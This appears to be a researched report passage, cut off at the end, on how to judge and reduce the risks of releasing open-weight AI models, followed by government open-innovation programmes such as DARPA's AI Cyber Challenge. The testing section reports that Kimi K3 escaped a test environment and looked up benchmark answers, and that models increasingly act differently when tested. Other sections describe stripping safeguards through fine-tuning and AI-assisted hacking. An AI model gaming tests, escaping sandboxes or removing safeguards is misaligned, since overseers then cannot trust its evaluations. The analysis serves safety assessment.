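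In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. An agent is the software that directs a model, and it can be open source even if the model is closed, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

The best evidence of actual misuse came on 24 November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

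The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the agency also identified resold access as a cause, so nobody knows how many of the attacks depended on open weights. If the criminals who used open models could have bought access to closed ones instead, the marginal risk was lower than the number of attacks suggests. But an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so investigators probably miss some cases. The evidence so far fits Lambert's "acceleration" much better than Wiblin's "disaster", though it covers only about three months.

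Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable open model depends largely on how quickly fixes reach users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, so an attacker may be able to read a published fix up to seven days before most users receive it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 at most two days to produce an attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attack that took the full two days could leave users exposed for up to five more. Ament and colleagues do not say which side gains overall, but they recommend that software makers issue updates faster and keep fixes private until they can distribute them.

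Software makers can find and fix vulnerabilities in their products whether or not anyone releases another open model, and doing so also protects against attackers who use closed models. Organisations that take months to install updates are much worse off, because capable open models make attacks on them cheaper, and they lack the staff to make much use of the models themselves.

### Biological risk

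Biological weapons need separate treatment because the harm could be far greater and the defences far slower. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes many months. Biological attacks are also very rare, so researchers have to rely on tests instead of counting incidents as they do in computer security.

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough assessments of an open model before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate the worst an outsider might do with it. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already available to download, had similar scores. The best models came within five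 points of the estimated score of human experts.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not advance it substantially, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. The conclusion was about marginal risk, so it depended on what DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released. Without those releases, the same scores would have been a stronger argument for withholding gpt-oss.

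Answering written questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether the models were the reason.

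The trial is reassuring about beginners using 2025 models, but it didn't cover people with some training, who may be more dangerous, or the much stronger models released since. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. It may not have caught up in biology, but open developers can expect similar doubts about their own models, and they cannot add filters to copies that other people already have.

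The formula from the worked example is not much help here, because no test can distinguish a one-in-100,000 chance from a one-in-ten-million chance. If a release added a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that caused $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, more than five times the largest marginal risk in the table. With a chance of one in ten million, it would be $1 million. A developer therefore has to decide how much doubt to accept before making a release it cannot reverse. The case for withholding weights is stronger for a model with unusual skill in biology than for one that is good at hacking, even though there is much more evidence of actual misuse in hacking.

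## Ways of making open release safer

Downloaded model weights don't include the controls placed around a closed model, so the developer of an open model has to do most of the safety work before release, starting with the training data.

### Filtering the training data

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it later. Filtering avoids this problem by deleting dangerous text from the data before training starts. A little further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse requests, but anyone who wants to add the missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

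O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material that might help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier selected which of those to delete. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

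The filtered models did much worse than the others on exam questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

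The filtered models could use the missing facts when the researchers put them into the prompt, as a search tool would. This weakness limits the protection considerably now that AI agents routinely look things up, although an attacker still has to find good material and recognise it. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to models hundreds of times larger. Casper and colleagues note that such models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

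Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has had little lasting effect on a model's knowledge of narrow scientific topics, or on general tendencies such as using abusive language. OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much text they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

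Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need to understand ordinary code.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a model before releasing its weights. According to Maier, the company had noticed that its model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it received more training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

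Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The figure for DeepSeek's model comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
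| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts** | 90.5% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open model** | 85.7% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released** | 81.0% |
| **Kimi K3, its predecessor** | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3. Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 54% to 42%. Even so, the model kept most of its new hacking skill, presumably because that skill came from better programming in general.

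The timing of the filtering probably mattered too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. Leaving security material out of the new training did not remove what K3 had already learned. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the filtered text, so the K3.1 Pro result is a poor guide to how much filtering from the start could limit a model's hacking ability.

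Judged by marginal risk, the cuts helped. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash, which was already open, on this test. Instead it scored lower. But the released model still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as published, and someone with enough money and skill could train it further on the kind of security tasks that Moonshot left out.

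Moonshot is one of the few developers to have published a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure. The comparison is less useful because outsiders cannot repeat it. The test is private, and Moonshot understandably did not publish the unfiltered version.

### Tamper resistance

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model. Most work on tamper resistance leaves the knowledge in and is meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests even after someone alters its weights.

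One approach is to rehearse the tampering during training. The developer's software copies the model, simulates an attempt to strip the copy's safeguards, and measures how harmful the altered copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the next attempt will achieve less. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

loss on ordinary tasks + λ × harmfulness of the altered copy

where λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for more resistance. The second term makes training expensive, because each rehearsal is a short training run of its own. It also covers only the kinds of tampering that the developer thought to simulate.

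A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have recovered the knowledge with very little effort.

Inventors of these defences have usually reported better results than others could reproduce. Papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) says outside testers have found that the best methods hold for only several hundred. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* also came from the inventors' own tests, so that figure deserves some caution.

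Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of a Llama model with special defences added. They tampered with each model in nine ways, running 40 trials of each to find the most damaging settings. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, to exclude models that had become compliant but useless.

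Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering, with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully helpful with harmful requests). Some defences may be useful against careless or unskilled users, but none that Hossain and colleagues tested could justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. The study measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests and did not focus on filtering, so it does not overturn the *Deep Ignorance* results.

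Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. But only one person has to bear that burden. If stripping a model's safeguards cost $100,000 and 10,000 people then downloaded the altered copy, the cost would be $10 per person. A tamper-resistant model therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, which is a much higher standard than stopping a typical user.

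Two more ambitious ideas might avoid this problem. Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer could publish the rest of the model. This would allow selective revealing within a single model. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues say that separating abilities has worked only at small scale and that nobody has demonstrated the encryption method on a frontier model.

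### Testing for the worst case

If users can remove a model's safeguards, testing it with them on will understate the danger. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference grows as models get larger. They recommend that developers test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights.

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, described earlier, was a test of this kind. Wallace and colleagues played an attacker with OpenAI's own skills and computers. They trained one version for biology, with web search, and another to solve hacking challenges.

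Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, though only slightly in biology. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk in both fields.

The design is a clear improvement on testing only the finished product, and few attackers could match the effort that went into it. But besides relying on written questions, it left two things open:

- **What people will do later.** Wallace and colleagues used the methods and tools of mid-2025, while the weights will remain available as both improve. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of the larger gpt-oss model a month.
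- **Whether o3 was the right yardstick.** OpenAI offered o3 through a service that it could monitor and change. The same ability is more dangerous in a model without those controls, so a score just below o3's is less reassuring than it looks.

Tse and colleagues address the second problem by setting a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. They don't say how much lower it should be.

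Tests are also becoming less reliable. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Exploiting loopholes can make a model look more capable than it is, which wastes some of the developer's time. The more serious problem is that a model can look safer than it is by behaving differently when tested, which may lead the developer to publish a dangerous model.

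### Staged release and vetted access

A developer that remains unsure after testing can widen access gradually. It might first offer the model through its own service, then let selected researchers study the weights, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it released successively larger versions of GPT-2, and Z.ai let security partners try GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

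The early stages are useful because the developer can still reverse a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues note, OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two ways to give researchers access without a full release. The first is a verified download for people with suitable credentials. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive records with approved researchers who agree to protect them. The second is a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can work with a model but cannot take the raw weights away.

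A verified download is riskier than a sandbox because any recipient can leak the file, as happened with Meta's first Llama. A sandbox largely avoids this risk, but its operator has to provide computing power for as long as researchers need it. The sandbox must also allow the experiments they wanted the weights for, such as editing individual layers. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that both arrangements need continuing investment and supervision.

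Staged release also helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. Many large AI companies have tried to commit themselves in advance through frontier safety policies, which say what they will do if a model's tested abilities cross a threshold. Crossing a lower threshold might restrict a model to verified users, and crossing a higher one might rule out public release. Zhang says it is unclear whether companies would keep these promises under pressure. A promise of a two-week delay, with no published condition for cancelling the release, is easier to keep but gives the public much less assurance.

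### The November 2026 framework

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is an attempt to turn all these measures into one procedure. It adapts a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, much of which assumed that the developer would still control the model after release. It applies only to open models whose abilities in dangerous fields are near the frontier, and takes a developer through six stages:

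1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists how open release could make misuse or accidents worse. Accidents include harmless fine-tuning that happens to weaken a model's safeguards, and flaws that spread from one model to its many derivatives.
2. **Set thresholds.** "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" give early warning. To decide whether a release would cross one, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm.
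3. **Analyse the risks.** Before training, the developer examines the data and estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Before release, it simulates tampering and compares the model with existing tools. It repeats the relevant tests after any major change.
4. **Evaluate the model.** A model in the green zone is suitable for full release. One in the yellow zone gets a staged or restricted release, and one in the red zone is withheld until the developer has reassessed it.
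5. **Reduce the risks.** The developer can filter data, train for tamper resistance and choose a narrower form of release. Afterwards it can try to trace derivatives and work with the websites that distribute them.
6. **Assign responsibility.** The developer sets up internal oversight, and the companies that adapt, host or build on the model do the same.

The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

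It is unusual for a company that publishes its best weights to publicly endorse conditions for withholding them. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting access to a yellow-zone model stops working as soon as its weights become public. A model in that zone has to stay restricted until new evidence or better safeguards move it into the green zone.

The framework's weak point is how it assigns models to zones. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four factors but give no formula or numbers for combining them, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it was in or what finding would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. These omissions matter more because Z.ai had a commercial interest in both the model and the framework.

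The framework also bases the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with closed models. An open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro similarly, saying that it trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate how much risk a release adds, but as closed models improve, a model far behind them can still be more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk add up and recommend that developers periodically review their thresholds.

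After release, the framework depends heavily on other companies. A developer can embed a hidden signal in the weights to help identify derivatives, but a determined person can remove it. People who upload altered models often drop the original restrictions on use. Hosting companies could check their customers' identities and watch for abuse, but none blocked Epoch AI's work on Firefox with GLM-5.3.

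### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels made an earlier proposal with a stricter starting point. They wrote it in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. It would sort models into tiers of access based on how safe their developers could show them to be.

| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
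|---|---|---|
| **Condition for full release** | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks effectively |
| **Who sets the thresholds** | Mainly the developer, using the framework's red and yellow lines | Public AI safety institutes, with help from experts in fields such as biology |
| **Options between open and closed** | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, restricted downloads or a hosted service | Verified downloads or sandboxes |
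| **Most dangerous models** | The developer suspends release and reassesses the model | Some may never be safe enough for any open tier |

The two proposals would often lead to the same decision. They differ most over a model whose tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would keep it restricted, because the developer has not shown that it is safe. Tse and colleagues leave more room for judgement, including about the benefits of release. If Krueger is right that current tests cannot prove safety, a strict reading of the tiered proposal would keep many frontier models closed for years. Its supporters might think that reasonable in biology, but it would be harder to defend for a model that mainly helps people write software.

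Putting public institutes in charge of thresholds would reduce the conflict of interest that developers face when they judge their own models. But the institutes have different priorities and, in many countries, no power to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues would like to see international standards eventually, but expect formal ones to develop too slowly to keep up with AI.

### Small users and unrestrained developers

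Vetting tends to favour large organisations because whoever runs the programme needs evidence they can check, such as an employer, a publication record or a security certificate. A bank or well-known university can easily supply this, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none of it. Z.ai raised the same concern when it announced GLM-5.3.

How much restricted access hurts small firms depends on how long it lasts. A small firm loses little if it gets a model two weeks after its larger competitors. If a model stays in a restricted tier permanently, the firm may never get it, and the developer's choice of approved users starts to shape the market. A public body could handle applications instead of the developer and help small applicants with the paperwork. That body would need funding, and any programme that admits more people is easier for a criminal to join.

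A more serious objection is that one unrestrained developer can undo everyone else's caution. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people develop weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on a combined measure of general ability, was free to download. As they concede, general benchmarks don't measure how well a model can help develop weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But Anthropic's policy could not have affected DeepSeek's decision to release R1 openly.

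The problem grows with the number of developers. If five companies could each publish a dangerous model and each had an independent 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all five would withhold it would be 59%. The least cautious company therefore largely determines what attackers can get. It may also attract users from the others, which would give every company a reason to relax its rules.

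This is a good argument for common rules, but it does little to excuse a company whose model is ahead of the alternatives. In Moonshot's own test, none of the other open models it compared matched the version of K3.1 Pro that it kept private. If Moonshot had published that version, caution at DeepSeek or Z.ai would have made no difference.

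## How governments run technology programmes as open innovation

Governments also practise open innovation, usually to get something their own laboratories and regular contractors have failed to supply. They offer prizes, invite proposals, persuade companies to share their tools, and pay for computers and models that outsiders can use.

A state normally buys new technology by writing down what it wants and asking firms to bid. This works well for a familiar product, such as a bridge, but officials cannot ask for a technology they don't know is possible. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, add that a small group of firms may come to specialise in answering such requests, which cuts the government off from everyone else. Inviting open suggestions also has a drawback, because officials may have to read many useless ones.

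American defence officials had reason to worry that their usual suppliers were falling behind on innovation. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the largest defence contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defence in 1976, but 15% to 40% fewer in 2019. The estimate is based on patents, weighted by citations from later patents, so it misses work that contractors kept secret.

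The main programmes in this section divide the decisions, costs and rights in different ways.

| | Who sets the problem | Who takes part | Who pays | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Cyber Challenge (US)** | The government | Any team that qualifies | The government, with donations from AI companies | The teams, but finalists must publish their code |
| **Air Force open topics (US)** | The applicants | Small firms | The government | The firms, though the government usually gets a licence |
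| **AI open innovation platforms (China)** | The host company proposes a field and a ministry approves it | Leading companies as hosts, smaller ones as users | Mainly the hosts | The hosts, but they must offer shared services |
| **Apertus (Switzerland)** | Public universities | Their researchers, with the results open to all | The public | Anyone can use the model under a permissive licence |

### Prize contests

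A prize suits a government that can recognise success but doesn't know how to achieve it. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies. Nicolas Appert won in 1809 by heating food in sealed jars, and had to publish the method to collect the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* explains that the sponsor pays only for success and doesn't have to predict who will achieve it. Contestants bear the cost of failure, which can put off people who have little money.

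Since 2010, *Prize competitions*, a section of the U.S. Code, has allowed the head of any US federal agency to run prize contests. Companies can win cash only if they are incorporated and mainly based in the United States, and individuals must be citizens or permanent residents. Private donors can contribute to the prize, but the agency can't announce a contest until all the prize money has been appropriated or promised in writing. The government gets no rights to an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, although it may negotiate a licence.

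Agencies held 7 contests under this law in fiscal year 2011 and 67 in fiscal year 2018, while the prize money offered rose from $247,000 to over $37 million. In 2020, the Congressional Research Service found little information on whether the contests had led to more innovation than grants or contracts would have.

The best-known American contests came from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, which has had its own power to award prizes since 1999. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No entrant got further than eight miles. The following year, five vehicles finished a similar course and Stanford University's won $2 million. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's driverless-car project. The contests brought together many of the people who later built the industry, but passengers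 could not hail a driverless taxi until well over a decade afterwards.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, launched a two-year contest to protect open-source software, which hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. Entrants had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds flaws in other programs and repairs them without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part, reports that 42 teams entered and that each of the seven finalists received $2 million. The three winners shared another $8.5 million.

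Teams had to agree to publish their systems under an open-source licence to accept the prizes and compete in the final, according to DARPA (2024). The government could therefore make the software public without owning it. Appert's prize for preserving food in jars also required publication.

The final took place in summer 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, such as the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws by hand so that language models could not recall them from their training data. Each system ran for about 143 hours with no help from its makers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and at least $50,000 in credits for commercial language models.

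The scoring rewarded the work that would save a software developer the most time:

- A team earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to 6 for a patch that repaired it without breaking the program.
- It earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a warning from another security tool was genuine.
- It could gain up to 7 points for correctly linking a flaw to its patch and to any related warning, or lose up to 7 for a wrong link.

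Most submissions lost value over time, down to half by the deadline. Teams also lost part of their score for inaccurate submissions. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a simple formula:

share of score lost = (1 − accuracy)⁴

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Teams could therefore risk trying uncertain ideas, but not sending the organisers large numbers of guesses.

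Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws, but the $152 doesn't appear to include the cost of developing the systems.

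Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits came second and Theori, an American and South Korean company, came third. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept working while those of both runners-up stopped partway through the final.

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Georgia Tech, tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes, found 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. The contest was therefore partly a test of engineering, which is reasonable because developers need tools that don't break down. The finalists also found 22 flaws that the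 fuzzer missed, mostly by using language models to work out what kind of input a program expected.

Patches were a weaker point. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler AI tools, human reviewers rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did, so a developer who accepts such patches unread may be replacing one flaw with another. Patch accuracy was about 80% for the top two teams but below a third for two other finalists.

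### What became of the finalists' systems

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 on the day of the results, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27. Some were not security problems, because the projects' documentation described such crashes as expected. Others no longer existed, because the projects had since changed their code.

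All seven teams agreed to release their systems, and the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* also includes the challenges and the software that ran the contest. Few people could use the systems at first because the teams had built them for large cloud installations with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. A volunteer who maintains a small project may have only one computer. Team Atlanta's members have since helped develop OSS-CRS, which runs such systems on ordinary machines. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, now hosts OSS-CRS.

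DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 of the money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste adds that one finalist, FuzzingBrain, has reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that the projects have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Some of these flaws may be among the 83.

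Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others could not get internal permission. Even when a prize funds a tool's development, the intended users still need staff, money and a reason to adopt it.

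Nobody knows how much the contest sped up the arrival of these tools, because commercial models improved quickly during the same period and soon became good at finding flaws themselves. The contest's clearest contribution is a set of working systems that anyone can inspect and adapt, but most of them still depend on closed models. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used them in the final, because paying for a commercial model was cheaper and more predictable. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for open models in future contests.

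### The Air Force's open topics

In 2018 the US Air Force let small firms define the problem to be solved, which the organiser has to do in a contest. It did so within the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies pay small firms to develop new technology. A first award pays for a feasibility study, and a larger second one can pay for a prototype.

The Air Force had traditionally written a narrow description, called a topic, for each competition. One topic was for a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. Under the new open topics, a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The first award under an open topic was about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a traditional one. Both kinds of topic ran at the same time and used the same review process, which made them unusually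 easy to compare.

Winners usually do better than losers because they were better firms to start with. Howell and colleagues dealt with this by using the evaluators' scores. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many proposals won. A firm just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, so a sudden difference in their later success is probably due to the award. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

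outcome = a + b₁ × won + b₂ × won × open + adjustments for rank, score and topic

Here "won" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and "open" is 1 for open topics and 0 for specified ones. The effect of winning a specified topic is b₁, and the effect of winning an open one is b₁ + b₂. For later defence contracts, b₁ was −8.6 percentage points and b₂ was 20, so winning an open topic raised a firm's chance of getting a contract by 11.4 points.

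The main sample consisted of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning a specified topic | Effect of winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence contract outside SBIR** | No clear effect | +11.4 points |
| **Venture capital** | No clear effect | About +12 points |
| **Any patent** | Possibly negative | +8.9 points |
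| **Highly original patent** | No clear effect | +7 points |
| **More SBIR awards** | Probably positive | No clear effect |

The last row matters because officials worried about "SBIR mills", firms that rely on repeated research awards and never sell the military a product. Specified topics seem to have encouraged this, but open topics had not, at least in their first few years.

### Why openness may have made the difference

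The open topics attracted different applicants, which could by itself explain the results. These firms were more likely to already have venture capital and to be based in a technology investment centre such as Silicon Valley. If such firms make better use of any award, the Air Force could have recruited them without changing its topics. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

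Adjusting for each firm's age, size and type of technology barely changed the results. Young and small firms did not account for the benefits. The effect on defence contracts, for instance, came mainly from older firms.

Next they compared the specified topics with one another, using the variety of proposals each topic received to measure how loosely it was described. They reasoned that a looser description attracts a wider range of ideas. Winning a looser topic led to more patents, and more original ones, than winning a narrow topic.

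Finally, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied for a specified topic before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning an open topic raised the chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the firms' characteristics. Differences in which firms apply may therefore explain much of the gain in investment, but they explain the gains in contracts and patents much less well.

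A likely reason for those gains is that the Air Force knows its problems and the firm knows what its technology can do, but neither knows enough to match the two alone. An officer who writes a specified topic has to guess which technology would help. An open award instead pays the firm to find a unit that might want its product. A firm that finds one has more reason to invest in the product and a stronger case to make to investors. Many of the firms were already developing the technology for civilian customers. The effect on defence contracts was larger among firms outside aerospace and defence (16.4 points, compared with 9.4 in the matching full sample), which fits this explanation.

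The study's main estimates have wide ranges of uncertainty. The later contract did not have to involve the same technology as the award, and the researchers could not observe whether the equipment worked. A project on a specified topic might also solve a dull but pressing problem, such as corrosion on an old aircraft, without leading to patents or venture capital. Howell and colleagues answer that the military cannot use SBIR technology without a further contract, so a useful solution should lead to one. This is a good answer for most projects. Two of the researchers also had ties to the programme, since Jason Rathje works for the Air Force and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research.

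Anduril, which makes military drones and software, is the kind of success officials hoped for. It got its first government contract from an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. But it already had venture capital when it applied and might have succeeded anyway, so the comparison of narrow winners and losers is much better evidence.

The Air Force's open topics appeared to succeed, so in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to offer at least one open topic a year. The Air Force planned to spend 80% of its SBIR budget on open topics. It opened new calls in April 2026, after Congress renewed the programme until 2031 (Clouse, 2026, *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*).

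The results support using open calls when useful technology already exists in civilian markets and the buyer doesn't know about it. They are a poor guide to buying a nuclear submarine, which has no civilian equivalent and whose parts must all fit one design.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union reached a similar conclusion about its research funding at about the same time. Bogers and colleagues, including Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, describe the "Three Opens" policy of open innovation, open science and openness to the world. The policy covers the whole route from a publicly funded discovery to a product, and open calls are only one part of it.

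The European Commission requires the researchers it funds to make their papers free to read, and it refunds the publishers' fees. Projects must also share their data where possible. This outbound flow of knowledge costs the researchers little because they rarely earn money from their papers.

The next step is to fund ideas that don't fit an official category. The European Commission traditionally issued separate calls for fields such as energy, transport and digital technology. Bogers and colleagues argue that the most interesting inventions often combine several fields, and present the new European Innovation Council as a way to fund them. The EU's largest programme for small innovative firms and the US Air Force both began using open topics in 2018.

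In 2014 venture capital firms invested about €5 billion in the EU and €26 billion in the United States. The European Commission therefore helped set up investment funds worth more than €1.6 billion, most of it from private investors. It also introduced "Innovation Deals", in which companies and regulators work out whether an existing law really blocks a new product.

Moedas was describing his own policy, and the article contains no evaluation of it. The €1.6 billion in new funds was also less than a tenth of the gap in a single year. Howell and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Santoleri and others that found European research grants had strong positive effects on firms' investment and patents, but this finding doesn't show whether open topics did better than specified ones.

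### China's open innovation platforms

In China, the government asked leading companies to open part of their technology to smaller ones. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to build "open innovation platforms" for AI: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical images and iFlytek for speech. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018. *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) reported that ten more companies joined in August 2019, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

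That month the ministry also published its rules for choosing and supervising hosts, *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019). They work as follows:

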